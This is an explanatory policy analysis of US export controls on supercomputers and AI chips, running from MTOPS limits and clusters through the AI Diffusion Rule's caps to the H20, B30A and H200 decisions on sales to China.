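The increase also caused friction with other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Their control level was still 28,000 MTOPS, and some complained that the United States had acted alone. Commerce said that the American control level was also still 28,000, with an exception that let companies ship computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries without a licence. GAO answered that the exception had the same practical effect as raising the control level. Most members already favoured removing computers from the control list altogether.

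### The dispute over clusters

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that share a job over a network. By May 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, more than three times the limit that the administration set for China in February 2000. In December 2000, GAO called the control system ineffective because of such clusters, and Commerce later quoted that finding to GAO to defend the 2002 increase.

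The State Department took the argument furthest. It agreed that the President's report had gaps but held that the government could no longer control high-performance computers effectively. It believed clusters could do the same work as controlled machines in the vast majority of cases. The American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore were moving towards clusters, and some of the countries subject to the controls were among the most skilled at writing cluster software. A few algorithms ran poorly on clusters, but State did not think this would stop a determined country from reaching its goal.

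A Defense Department study of October 2001 found instead that clusters did not match the overall performance of the single large systems that American companies sold, and that foreign clusters should not be used to justify lifting controls on every class of fast computer. The department was divided. The offices of two deputy under secretaries believed that countries such as China could build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS, and that this made the controls ineffective. Officials at the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought that these countries still faced serious obstacles.

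The technical evidence partly supported each side. Livermore estimated in 2000 that commercial clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel computers, and that linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. Running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between machines by hand. India and China, however, had plenty of skilled people who could do this cheaply. Clusters also worked poorly for problems that programmers could not divide into parts and for battlefield tasks that needed answers very quickly.

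GAO held in 2002 that clustering weakened the controls but still left a buyer with a slower machine and more work. The government removed that obstacle when it raised the limit to 190,000, because a Chinese laboratory could then simply buy the large machine. It seems that a control can be useful even if buyers can get around it, provided that doing so is slow or difficult. Whether clustering is difficult enough is now also a question for older AI chips. But the delay it causes is worth less as clusters improve, and no agency had estimated that value.

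### A new measure in 2006

The Wassenaar members agreed in December 2005 to replace MTOPS, and the United States adopted the new measure on 24 April 2006 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). In 2003, the House had voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1998 act's requirements for computers.

The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the precise arithmetic that scientific work needs. MTOPS had also counted operations on shorter numbers, which cheap processors could do in abundance, and this overstated their scientific capability by as much as a factor of two. (TPP does count short-number arithmetic, which AI models use heavily.) An engineer takes the machine's peak speed in teraflops, or trillions of such calculations per second, and multiplies it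 by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so the highest unweighted speeds below it were:

Vector: 0.75 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.83 teraflops

Other: 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 teraflops

Without a licence, an American company could therefore sell China an ordinary machine with three times the peak speed of the fastest vector machine it could sell. The two weights partly settled the argument over clusters. State had been right that general computing power was spreading beyond control, and BIS cited Chinese clusters among the world's 500 fastest computers as a reason for the new limit. The Defense study had also been right that some specialised machines were still worth controlling, and the higher weight kept vector systems under a tighter limit.

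The duty to report to Congress remained after the measure changed. President Obama sent Congress another justification under the 1998 act on 1 June 2016, and BIS then raised the limit again.

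## The AI Diffusion Rule and clusters kept a year behind

In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) specified a lag in writing in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule capped the computing power that approved companies could install in a middle group of countries. BIS said the caps represented clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Before then, officials had denied that a two-generation lag was ever the goal for chipmaking equipment, and nobody had chosen a lag for supercomputers.

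BIS left its strict rules for China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries unchanged. Companies from eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally keep buying the best chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. All other countries were in the middle group, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Singapore.

BIS held back countries that were mostly on good terms with Washington for two reasons. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and officials thought the risk of theft or diversion was greatest at the frontier. Officials also wanted time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread around the world. Customers in the middle group could still use the best American models over the internet, because BIS put no new restrictions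 on remote access to them.

### A limit on the cluster

A company in the middle group could buy up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. To buy more, it had to apply for a licence, and BIS would presume approval until licensed chips in the country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. That allocation had to last through 2027, though BIS could double it for a government that promised to protect the chips.

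The 12-month lag applied to companies that wanted even more chips. A company that met a long list of security requirements could become a "national validated end user", with its own cap in each country where it operated. It could fill the cap with any chips, so in early 2025 it could have installed either 40,000 H100s or about 17,600 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of 36,000 each. Under the H200 decision, by contrast, Chinese customers can buy only an older chip.

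The table converts the caps into H100s. If each cap was 12 months behind the frontier, BIS expected the frontier cluster on a given date to be as large as the cap for one year later. The last column lists that expected size.

| Quarter | Cap (million TPP) | Cap in H100s | Implied frontier cluster in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 633 | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| 2025 Q2 | 949.5 | 60,000 | 170,000 |
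| 2025 Q3 | 1,266 | 80,000 | 220,000 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 270,000 |
| 2026 Q1 | 1,899 | 120,000 | 320,000 |
| 2026 Q2 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | |
| 2026 Q4 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | |
| 2027 Q1–Q4 | 5,064 | 320,000 | |

Every cap is an exact multiple of 15,825 TPP, almost exactly the rating of one H100, so BIS evidently set the caps in H100s and then converted them to TPP.

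Summaries of the rule often gave only the final limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* put it at 320,000 advanced chips through 2027, while CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* gave roughly 100,000, 270,000 and 320,000 for the ends of the three years. Both match the regulation but are easy to misread. The 320,000 was a limit on the total number of chips a company had installed, not an annual quota, and it applied separately to each company in each country. Ten validated companies in Malaysia could have had a total of 3.2 million H100s. None of these chips would have counted against Malaysia's allocation of 50,000, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

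The caps therefore kept a company's operations in one country a year behind, but not the country as a whole. They could also hold a company back by more than a year, because the capped total included chips that were running models for customers. A company that used half its chips this way would have had a training cluster only half the permitted size.

A smaller cluster could still train a powerful model. At 40 percent of peak speed, 40,000 H100s can do 10^26 operations in about ten weeks, and BIS used that number of operations as the point at which a model became powerful enough to control. A validated company would have had enough computing power to pass that point even under the first cap. But it could not have kept up with a company that had 120,000 H100s, which could do three times as many operations in the same ten weeks.

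### The forecast behind the schedule

BIS set these caps three years in advance from its own forecast so that companies could plan. They rose every quarter until 2027 but did not follow the actual frontier, so the lag would lengthen if American clusters grew faster than officials expected. BIS promised annual reviews only for later years. It said the forecast came from an extensive analysis of cluster sizes but gave no figures from it, so outsiders could only infer the forecast from the caps.

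Working backwards gives a forecast of 120,000 H100s for early 2025, which soon proved too low. In February 2025 Elon Musk's xAI said its Colossus cluster in Memphis had reached 200,000 Nvidia chips, mostly H100s. Under the rule, a validated company could not have built a cluster that size until the third quarter of 2026, almost a year and a half later. The comparison is a little unfair to BIS, because it was forecasting the cluster developers would need, and xAI may have built more than it needed.

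Plans for 2026 were larger again. CSIS cited projections by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that gigawatt-scale campuses would open in the United States within two years. A rack of Blackwell chips draws up to about 130 kilowatts and holds 72 of them. If a fifth of a campus's power goes to cooling and other equipment, the rest can run:

800,000 kW ÷ 130 kW × 72 ≈ 443,000 chips

That is equivalent to about a million H100s by TPP. One such campus would be three times the cluster that BIS expected in early 2026 and three times the cap for the end of 2027.

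The schedule also kept the cap at 320,000 H100s throughout 2027, another problem that better forecasting would not have fixed. If the cap was 12 months behind the frontier in the first quarter, it would have been 21 months behind by the last, unless American clusters had stopped growing early in 2026. Both problems would have made the lag longer than BIS announced.

### A second moving limit, for model weights

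BIS also controlled the weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Exporters would need a licence for the weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless it was an open-weight model, which anyone can download. At the time, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

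This threshold could rise without a new regulation. BIS saw little point in controlling a closed model when a better one was free to download, so it exempted closed models that had taken less training than it would take to match the best open one:

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and the number of operations needed to match the best open-weight model

If, for example, a developer released an open model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match using the most efficient published methods, closed models trained with fewer operations would be exempt from the control. An aggregate of widely used benchmarks would determine which models were equally capable. To give exporters certainty, BIS added that the threshold should not fall when training methods improved.

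A company could decide for itself whether its model was exempt, using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or it could ask BIS for a ruling. This process was much quicker than the supercomputer procedure, which required the President to send Congress a report. The exemption also revived the idea of foreign availability, since a Chinese company could loosen the American control by publishing a strong enough model.

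The weakness was that the rule used training operations as a proxy for ability. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might be no better than an open model trained with 5 × 10^25. The closed model would still need a licence, although nobody would have a reason to steal it. BIS itself noted that closed developers had private methods that got more ability out of the same computing power. One of them could therefore train a model better than any open one and still stay under the threshold.

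### The argument over the rule

Oracle, the American software and cloud company, attacked the plan before BIS published it. Oracle's *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) called it "highly complex and wildly overbroad" and argued that American companies had led each generation of technology because Washington regulated them lightly. A month later, Oracle's *America Last Relegating US National Security to Leading from Behind* (2025) objected more specifically that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had reportedly trained a current-generation model on previous-generation chips. If so, keeping a company's computing power a year behind may not keep its models a year behind.

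That is a good objection to any lag in hardware, though owners of larger clusters can adopt efficient methods too. Oracle also had money at stake, because it planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. BIS would have barred validated American companies from putting more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and CSIS thought Oracle would probably exceed that limit.

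Other industry groups called the rule "underinformed", according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. Benjamin Lee, an engineering professor at the University of Pennsylvania, shared the rule's aims but told TechNewsWorld that such controls might secure a narrow, short-term advantage while causing a broader, long-term loss of American leadership.

CSIS, arguing for the partner countries, expected India, the Gulf states and others to resent being publicly kept a generation behind, however much they invested. Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, were also in the middle group. Malaysia stood to lose most, because its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. Its basic allocation would have covered about 22,000 B200s, which need only about 40 megawatts, so most of the AI capacity planned there would have depended on validated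 companies. CSIS warned that countries in this position might develop mid-tier chips together or build on Chinese open models.

CSIS also objected that the caps would allow fewer chips as chips improved, since 320,000 H100s are equivalent to only 84,400 of Nvidia's later GB300s. But both quantities have the same total TPP, so the buyer loses no computing power by that measure. The objection is stronger for the country allocation, which stayed at 790 million TPP for three years while the frontier advanced.

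Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, defended the rule, saying her department had "taken pains" to hear from industry and lawmakers, but conceded that "no rule is perfect". Sullivan said agencies had worked on it for eight months with advice from companies. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the rule was meant to stop countries of concern from training advanced AI on chips sold abroad while still allowing everyday uses such as banking and telecommunications.

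A common reply to the partner countries was that few would notice the caps, because the United States and the 18 allies already had more than three-quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity. CSIS answered that this ignored countries, like Malaysia, whose plans depended on growth. It also thought it was worse to tell a country that it was not allowed to compete than to tell it that it would probably lose. These arguments did not settle whether 12 months was the right lag, and BIS had explained why it wanted a delay but not why it chose a year over six months or two years.

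### The end of the rule

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, complaining of "burdensome" requirements. CSIS had expected the Trump administration to keep the rule and probably expand it. Companies had been due to start complying 48 hours after the announcement, according to the research firm Kharon. Kessler told BIS staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). No exporter ever had to comply with the caps, so nobody found out whether BIS could count every chip a company had installed in a country.

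The interim period lasted 18 months. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that BIS's next target was the end of the fiscal year in September, which it also missed. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that the requirements for validated companies were still in the regulations in late August. The law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to decide for themselves how much compliance risk to take.

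BIS finally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights, in the same regulation that restricted remote access to chips. BIS kept a licence exception for companies that make chips and the rule's worldwide application to chips made abroad with American technology, according to Morrison Foerster.

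## Chips cut down for China, from the H20 to the B30A

For China, BIS limited individual chips rather than clusters, and Nvidia kept designing weaker chips that fell just below the limit. In August 2025 President Trump suggested a looser version of the same idea, saying he might let Nvidia sell China a chip from Blackwell, then its newest generation, cut down by 30 to 50 percent.

A chipmaker can produce a weaker chip cheaply by starting from a finished one. It can permanently switch off some of the processor's cores, as manufacturers already do to sell chips with small defects, or slow the links that connect the chip to others. Nvidia's best Blackwell chip, the B300, combines two pieces of silicon, called dies, that work as a single processor, so Nvidia can also package one die by itself and get roughly half a chip.

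Each way of cutting down a chip limits the buyer differently. Slower links between chips matter mainly when thousands of them train a model together. Removing cores slows the arithmetic but not the memory. A single-die version has half of nearly everything the full chip has, and the buyer can make up for that by ordering twice as many.

### From the A800 to the H20

The October 2022 rule covered chips with a processing score of at least 4,800, on a scale close to today's TPP, and links that moved at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, from the generation before Hopper, just met both conditions. A chip that missed either one was not covered, so Nvidia slowed the A100's links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result as the A800. It also slowed the H100's links and sold that version as the H800.

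| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |

Chinese customers lost no processing speed. The slower links between chips were a nuisance in training, but engineers could work around them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s using software it had written to reduce the traffic between chips.

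BIS dropped the link condition in October 2023, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had full-speed links and faster memory than the H100, but with most of the processor disabled. The H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lighter tier of the new controls began.

The H20 also had to pass the test of performance density, and here its wasted silicon helped. Its die is as big as the H100's, so its density is:

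2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

For a chip as fast as the H20, the full licence requirement began at a performance density of 5.92. With the same processing power on a 300-square-millimetre die, the chip would have had a density of 7.9 and needed a full licence. The rule therefore gave Nvidia a reason to switch off most of a large die instead of making a small one, and each H20 used as much processor silicon as an H100.

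In early December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around the limit and it still enabled AI, she would put it under export controls the next day. But Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, quotes her as also saying that American firms “can, will and should sell AI chips”. Nvidia sold the H20 for more than a year before Washington intervened.

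### What the H20 was good at

The H20 had 15 percent of the H100's speed as measured by TPP, so a Chinese company would have needed nearly seven H20s to replace one H100 for training. Running a finished model depends more on memory bandwidth, and the H20 had more of it. The H20 could read a 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second, compared with 48 for the H100, so a single user could get text about 19 percent faster.

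The advantage shrinks when a company serves many users at once. The chip then reads the parameters once for the whole batch but does separate arithmetic for each user. Suppose each parameter takes up one byte and needs two operations per user. The H20 spends about 0.47 milliseconds on arithmetic for each user in the batch, while the H100 is still held up for 20.9 milliseconds by reading the model:

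20.9 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 44 users

The H100 overtakes the H20 above roughly 44 users per batch. This estimate leaves out the earlier text of each conversation, which the chip also has to fetch from memory. Long conversations therefore favour the H20, as do models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

The H20 was also cheap. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put its price at $10,000 to $13,000, compared with $40,000 to $55,000 for an H200. At the midpoints of those ranges, the H20 offered more than three times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H200.

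### The "fourth best" defence

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because officials feared buyers would put the chips in supercomputers. In July the administration reversed course as part of an agreement with Beijing in trade talks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision*. Nvidia would still need licences, but the government said it would grant them.

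The administration also wanted a share of the revenue from these sales, and Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to pay 15 percent, as Trump confirmed in the Associated Press's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had projected $15 billion from H20 sales to China, and the government expected about $2 billion from Nvidia, according to NTD's *Trump Confirms AMD, Nvidia Will Pay 15 Percent Fee for Chip Sales*.

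Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the reversal on CNBC on 15 July. He said the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chip, and that he thought “fourth best is where we’ve come out” (Fortune, 2025). He said the strategy was to keep China reliant on American technology. Sacks called the H20 a “heavily deprecated chip”.

A ranking gives the order of the chips but not the distance between them. The third-best chip also becomes the fourth best as soon as Nvidia releases a better one. The word "deprecated" is inaccurate too, because it usually describes an old product that its maker no longer recommends. Nvidia designed the H20 in 2023 for Chinese customers, so it was not an aging American flagship.

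More than 20 former national security officials and researchers replied in a letter to the administration. The signatories included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Liza Tobin, who had handled China at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden. They called the H20 a “potent accelerator of China’s frontier AI capabilities” and argued that it was better at running models than the H100, which Washington had restricted because it was too advanced. They also said that Chinese AI companies had tried to order the H20 in bulk after DeepSeek's breakthrough that January, and that every H20 took up scarce manufacturing capacity that could have produced chips for American developers.

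The officials were right that TPP alone understated the H20's capabilities, but their comparison with the H100 was too sweeping. The H20 outperforms the H100 mainly on small batches and long conversations, and it is much worse for training. Sacks could fairly have called the chip slow, but AI companies were using more of their computing power to run models, and a limit on processing speed did little to restrict that work.

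In a 2025 letter to Lutnick, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called ranking American chips against each other “the wrong comparison”. He thought Commerce should compare the H20 with what Chinese factories could make in quantity, and proposed a limit on that basis. Moolenaar wrote that the H20 “significantly outperforms anything Chinese chipmakers like Huawei can currently produce”. That is true of memory bandwidth, where the H20 is 25 percent ahead of Huawei's 910C, but the 910C has about five times the H20's TPP. His point about quantity was stronger. Kessler had estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, and Nvidia could make far more.

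Moolenaar also had evidence that Chinese companies used the H20 to train models as well as run them. Tencent, the internet company, had reportedly trained one of its large models on H20s. He calculated that a cluster of about 4,550 H20s would meet the American legal definition of a supercomputer, which needs a licence whatever chips it contains.

Five Democratic senators, including Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, complained that the administration was treating a security control as a concession in a trade negotiation. This is a problem for any lag policy, because nobody can rely on the distance if officials will trade away the limit.

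### Beijing turns the chips down

Fortune relayed unconfirmed reports that Lutnick's remarks, meant to reassure Americans, had annoyed Chinese officials. Chinese officials also asked Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, citing American experts who had said that such chips could include tracking and remote shutdown technology. Huang said the accusation surprised him, because the Chinese government had urged Nvidia to obtain the licences.

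By October 2025 Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and of the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip. Nvidia already had a better chip in mind. The Institute for Progress thought Beijing might want companies to use domestic chips, or might be holding out for a better American one.

### Blackwell at a discount

On 11 August 2025, the day he confirmed the revenue deal, Trump called the H20 obsolete and raised the possibility of a weakened Blackwell. “In other words, take 30 per cent to 50 per cent off of it,” he told reporters, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). He did not say what the percentage would apply to, but reporters took him to mean computing power.

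Nvidia was reportedly planning a chip called the B30A, with one die and four stacks of memory where the B300 has two dies and eight stacks. It would have had half the B300's processing speed and half its memory bandwidth. The B300 does 15 quadrillion operations per second, as Domino Theory reported. Those are 4-bit operations, so its TPP is:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000

Cutting the B300's TPP by 50 percent gives 30,000, which is the B30A's TPP and nearly 13 times the H20's. A 30 percent cut gives 42,000, nearly 18 times the H20's. Trump would have had to cut the B300's TPP by 96 percent to match the H20.

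The B30A's lead over older chips depends on 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips cannot speed up in the same way. With 8-bit numbers, a B300 is only about as fast as the earlier B200, and half a B300 would score about 18,000, not much more than an H100. Developers were only starting to train models with 4-bit numbers in 2025. A Chinese company training with 8-bit numbers would therefore have gained less than the headline figure suggests, though the chip would still have been far faster than the H20.

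A percentage discount is also a US-pegged limit, because it rises as US chips improve. If Nvidia's next chip were twice as fast as the B300, Chinese buyers could get a half-speed version equivalent to the full B300 that Washington had refused them.

### Two halves for the price of one

The main objection to the B30A is that buyers can make up for its lower performance by buying more chips. If a chip has half the performance of a full chip and costs half as much, two of them provide the same computing power for the same money. The buyer pays extra only to house and connect the additional chips.

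The Institute for Progress estimated that extra cost. At reported prices of about $53,000 for a B300 and $22,500 for a B30A, two B30As would have cost $8,000 less than the B300 they replaced. But using B30As would also take twice as many servers, and each server needs its own processors, casing and cooling however good its AI chips are. To allow for this, the think tank looked at Hopper servers with eight chips each. A server of H200s cost about ten times as much as one H200, while a server of H20s cost about 13 times as much as one H20. Applying the same multiples gives $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server, so two B30A servers would cost about 1.1 times as much as one B300 server.

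Networking would cost twice as much because its cost grows with the number of chips. Energy would cost less, assuming a B300 server draws 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server. The table combines these estimates, using the typical cost breakdown of clusters used to train frontier models.

| | Share of a B300 cluster's cost | Cost with B30As | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.1 times | 0.78 |
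| Networking | 19% | 2 times | 0.38 |
| Energy | 10% | 0.8 times | 0.08 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.24 |

A Chinese company would have paid about 24 percent more than an American one for a cluster with the same peak speed and memory bandwidth. The think tank expected state subsidies to cover the difference easily.

The energy figure is doubtful because it comes from comparing H20 and H200 servers. The H20 had lost 85 percent of its processing speed, while the B30A would have lost only half. Two half-size chips probably draw about as much power as one full chip, or slightly more. But energy is a small part of the cost, so raising its multiple from 0.8 to 1.1 brings the total only to 1.27. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the larger building that twice as many servers would need.

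A better objection is that B30As may work together less efficiently than B300s. The two dies in a B300 exchange data inside the package, while a cluster of B30As would have to send some of that traffic over a much slower network. The Institute for Progress saw little reason to expect a large loss, since the B30A would have the same ratio of processing speed to memory bandwidth as the B300, and American developers already train on many kinds of chip. DeepSeek's success with the H800 supports that view. A 10 percent loss of efficiency would raise the cost of equal performance from 1.24 to about 1.38, still a modest penalty.

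The price matters more than any of this. If the government had taken a 15 percent cut, as it did with the H20, and Nvidia had passed all of it on, the penalty would have been about a third. If Nvidia had somehow managed to charge as much for a B30A server as for a B300 server, the cluster would have cost nearly 1.9 times as much. A government that wants a performance discount to hurt the buyer therefore also has to control the price or limit how many chips the buyer can get.

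The same figures show how deep a discount would have to be to hurt through networking alone. A buyer whose chips have lost a share *d* of their performance needs 1 ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many. If prices fall in proportion and only networking costs rise, the relative cost of the cluster is:

0.81 + 0.19 ÷ (1 − *d*)

Cutting a chip's processing speed by 30 percent multiplies the cost of a large training cluster by 1.08, and cutting it by 50 percent multiplies the cost by 1.19. The cost does not double until the cut reaches about 84 percent. The H20's processing speed was 85 percent below the H100's, so a cut that deep might have doubled the cost. Trump's range of 30 to 50 percent was much too small to have that effect.

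### How many chips China might have bought

Because two B30As can replace a B300, the number of chips sold matters more than how much each chip's performance is reduced. The Institute for Progress modeled nine scenarios for 2026. It expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies the equivalent of 167,000. It assumed that American buyers would get three-quarters of the American chips that did not go to China. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would therefore add 31 times as much AI computing power as China that year.

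In one of the milder export scenarios, China would buy 26 percent of the chips that Nvidia planned to make, which matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. Nvidia accounted for about 63 percent of American production, so China's total would be:

6.89 million × 0.63 × 0.26 + 0.167 million ≈ 1.3 million

If Nvidia could make extra chips to fill these orders, American buyers would still get 5.17 million, and their advantage would fall to four to one. If factories were already full, Chinese orders would displace American ones, and the advantage would fall to 3.3 to one. In the most extreme scenario, every American chipmaker would sell to China, which would buy 45 percent of the total and end the year slightly ahead.

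These scenarios depend on how much China would want and be allowed to buy. The no-export comparison also overstates the effect of controls because it assumes no smuggling, so the think tank included cases with smuggling too. If smugglers took 4 percent of American production, roughly the share it estimated for 2024, the American advantage would fall to between 11 and 12 even without legal exports.

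### The case for selling

Nvidia had a commercial reason to want the sale. MNI's *US-CHINA* reported that the company had made no new sales to China for two quarters, and that Huang was in talks with the administration about selling a Blackwell chip there and was willing to give the government a share. Huang had publicly called the controls a failure. In May 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years while local competitors gained customers and government support.

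On this view, the H20 was too weak to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia hardware and slow Huawei down, because Huawei's best chip had a higher processing speed. This is a reasonable objection to the "fourth best" policy, because buyers compare the fourth-best American chip with the best Chinese one.

The Institute for Progress answered that Huawei was limited by production rather than demand. It gathered five estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, ranging from 1 to 4 percent of American production. Many of Huawei's chips had defects, and China could barely make the high-bandwidth memory they needed. If Huawei could already sell every chip it made, Nvidia's sales would take few customers from it. Beijing could also keep demand for Huawei's chips high by restricting American ones.

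The Institute for Progress's scenarios, in which Chinese companies buy a quarter or more of Nvidia's output, will not happen if Beijing restricts American chips to protect Huawei. The institute expected the restrictions to be short-lived or to narrow, because China could not meet its own demand for chips.

The best evidence so far comes from the H200, which Trump approved in place of the B30A. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then stopped shipping them (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Those sales were a little over 2 percent of its data-centre revenue that quarter, which was $107.6 billion (Xinhua, 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). Beijing was still restricting imports a year after the think tank's forecast. Chinese companies might have pushed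 harder for a newer chip, but US approval does not guarantee large sales.

### The refusal and what followed

Trump met President Xi Jinping on 30 October 2025 and said afterwards that they had discussed chips but not approving Blackwell sales, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025). In November the administration decided against exporting a cut-down Blackwell. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that nobody outside the United States would have the most advanced chips.

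The next month, Trump approved sales to China of the H200, which is older than the B30A he had turned down and has about half its TPP. But the H200 can read a model from memory faster, because its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, while the B30A's would have been about 4,000.

A year later, at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years “because they’ll have something else”, according to *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). Nvidia first shipped Blackwell around the end of 2024, so the lag would be about four or five years, much longer than the 18 months that officials had claimed for the H200. His reason was odd, since Nvidia had already begun shipping something else, Rubin. When reporters asked on 29 November whether China should have access to Blackwell,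 Trump said no, according to Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026).

Congress may make the decision for him. In July, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had his AI Overwatch Act added to the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last of the committee leaders whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final bill. Congress had not passed the bill as of 5 December.

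Some Chinese buyers already have full Blackwell chips, rather than the B30A, which is half of one. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported in late November that sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the American price. That premium is far higher than the 24 percent a company would have paid to build the same computing power from B30As.

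## The H200 rule and the 18-month lag

On 8 December 2025, weeks after his administration decided against exports of a weakened Blackwell chip, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is a full-strength chip from the generation before Blackwell. The US government would receive 25 percent of the proceeds, which Trump called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

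Two days later, Albergotti reported a plan to use continuing licences to keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind and “hooked” on American technology. The plan would require the government to keep approving newer chips, because a customer limited to the H200 would eventually be able to get better chips from Huawei.

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 15 January 2026 does not mention 18 months. It has no schedule for raising its limits and does not require the bureau to review them. If the 18 months ran from a chip's first shipment, Nvidia could have exported the B200, which has more than twice the H200's TPP, to China from about the middle of 2026, but that did not happen.

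### Limits drawn around an AMD chip

The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below its ceilings of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table compares these two chips with others on either side of the limits.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
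| B30A (planned) | 30,000 | 4,000 | No |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| B300 | 60,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS seems to have set the limits to fit AMD's MI325X. That chip is less than half a percent below the TPP limit and 8 percent below the bandwidth limit, while the H200 could be about a third better on both measures and still qualify. Trump announced the policy as permission to sell the H200, but it also covered a chip with 32 percent more processing performance. AMD had sold few MI325Xs, however. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that all the MI325Xs sold by the end of 2025 together had the computing power of 97,000 H200s.

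The rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth or on the amount of memory packaged with the chip, although exporters have to report both.

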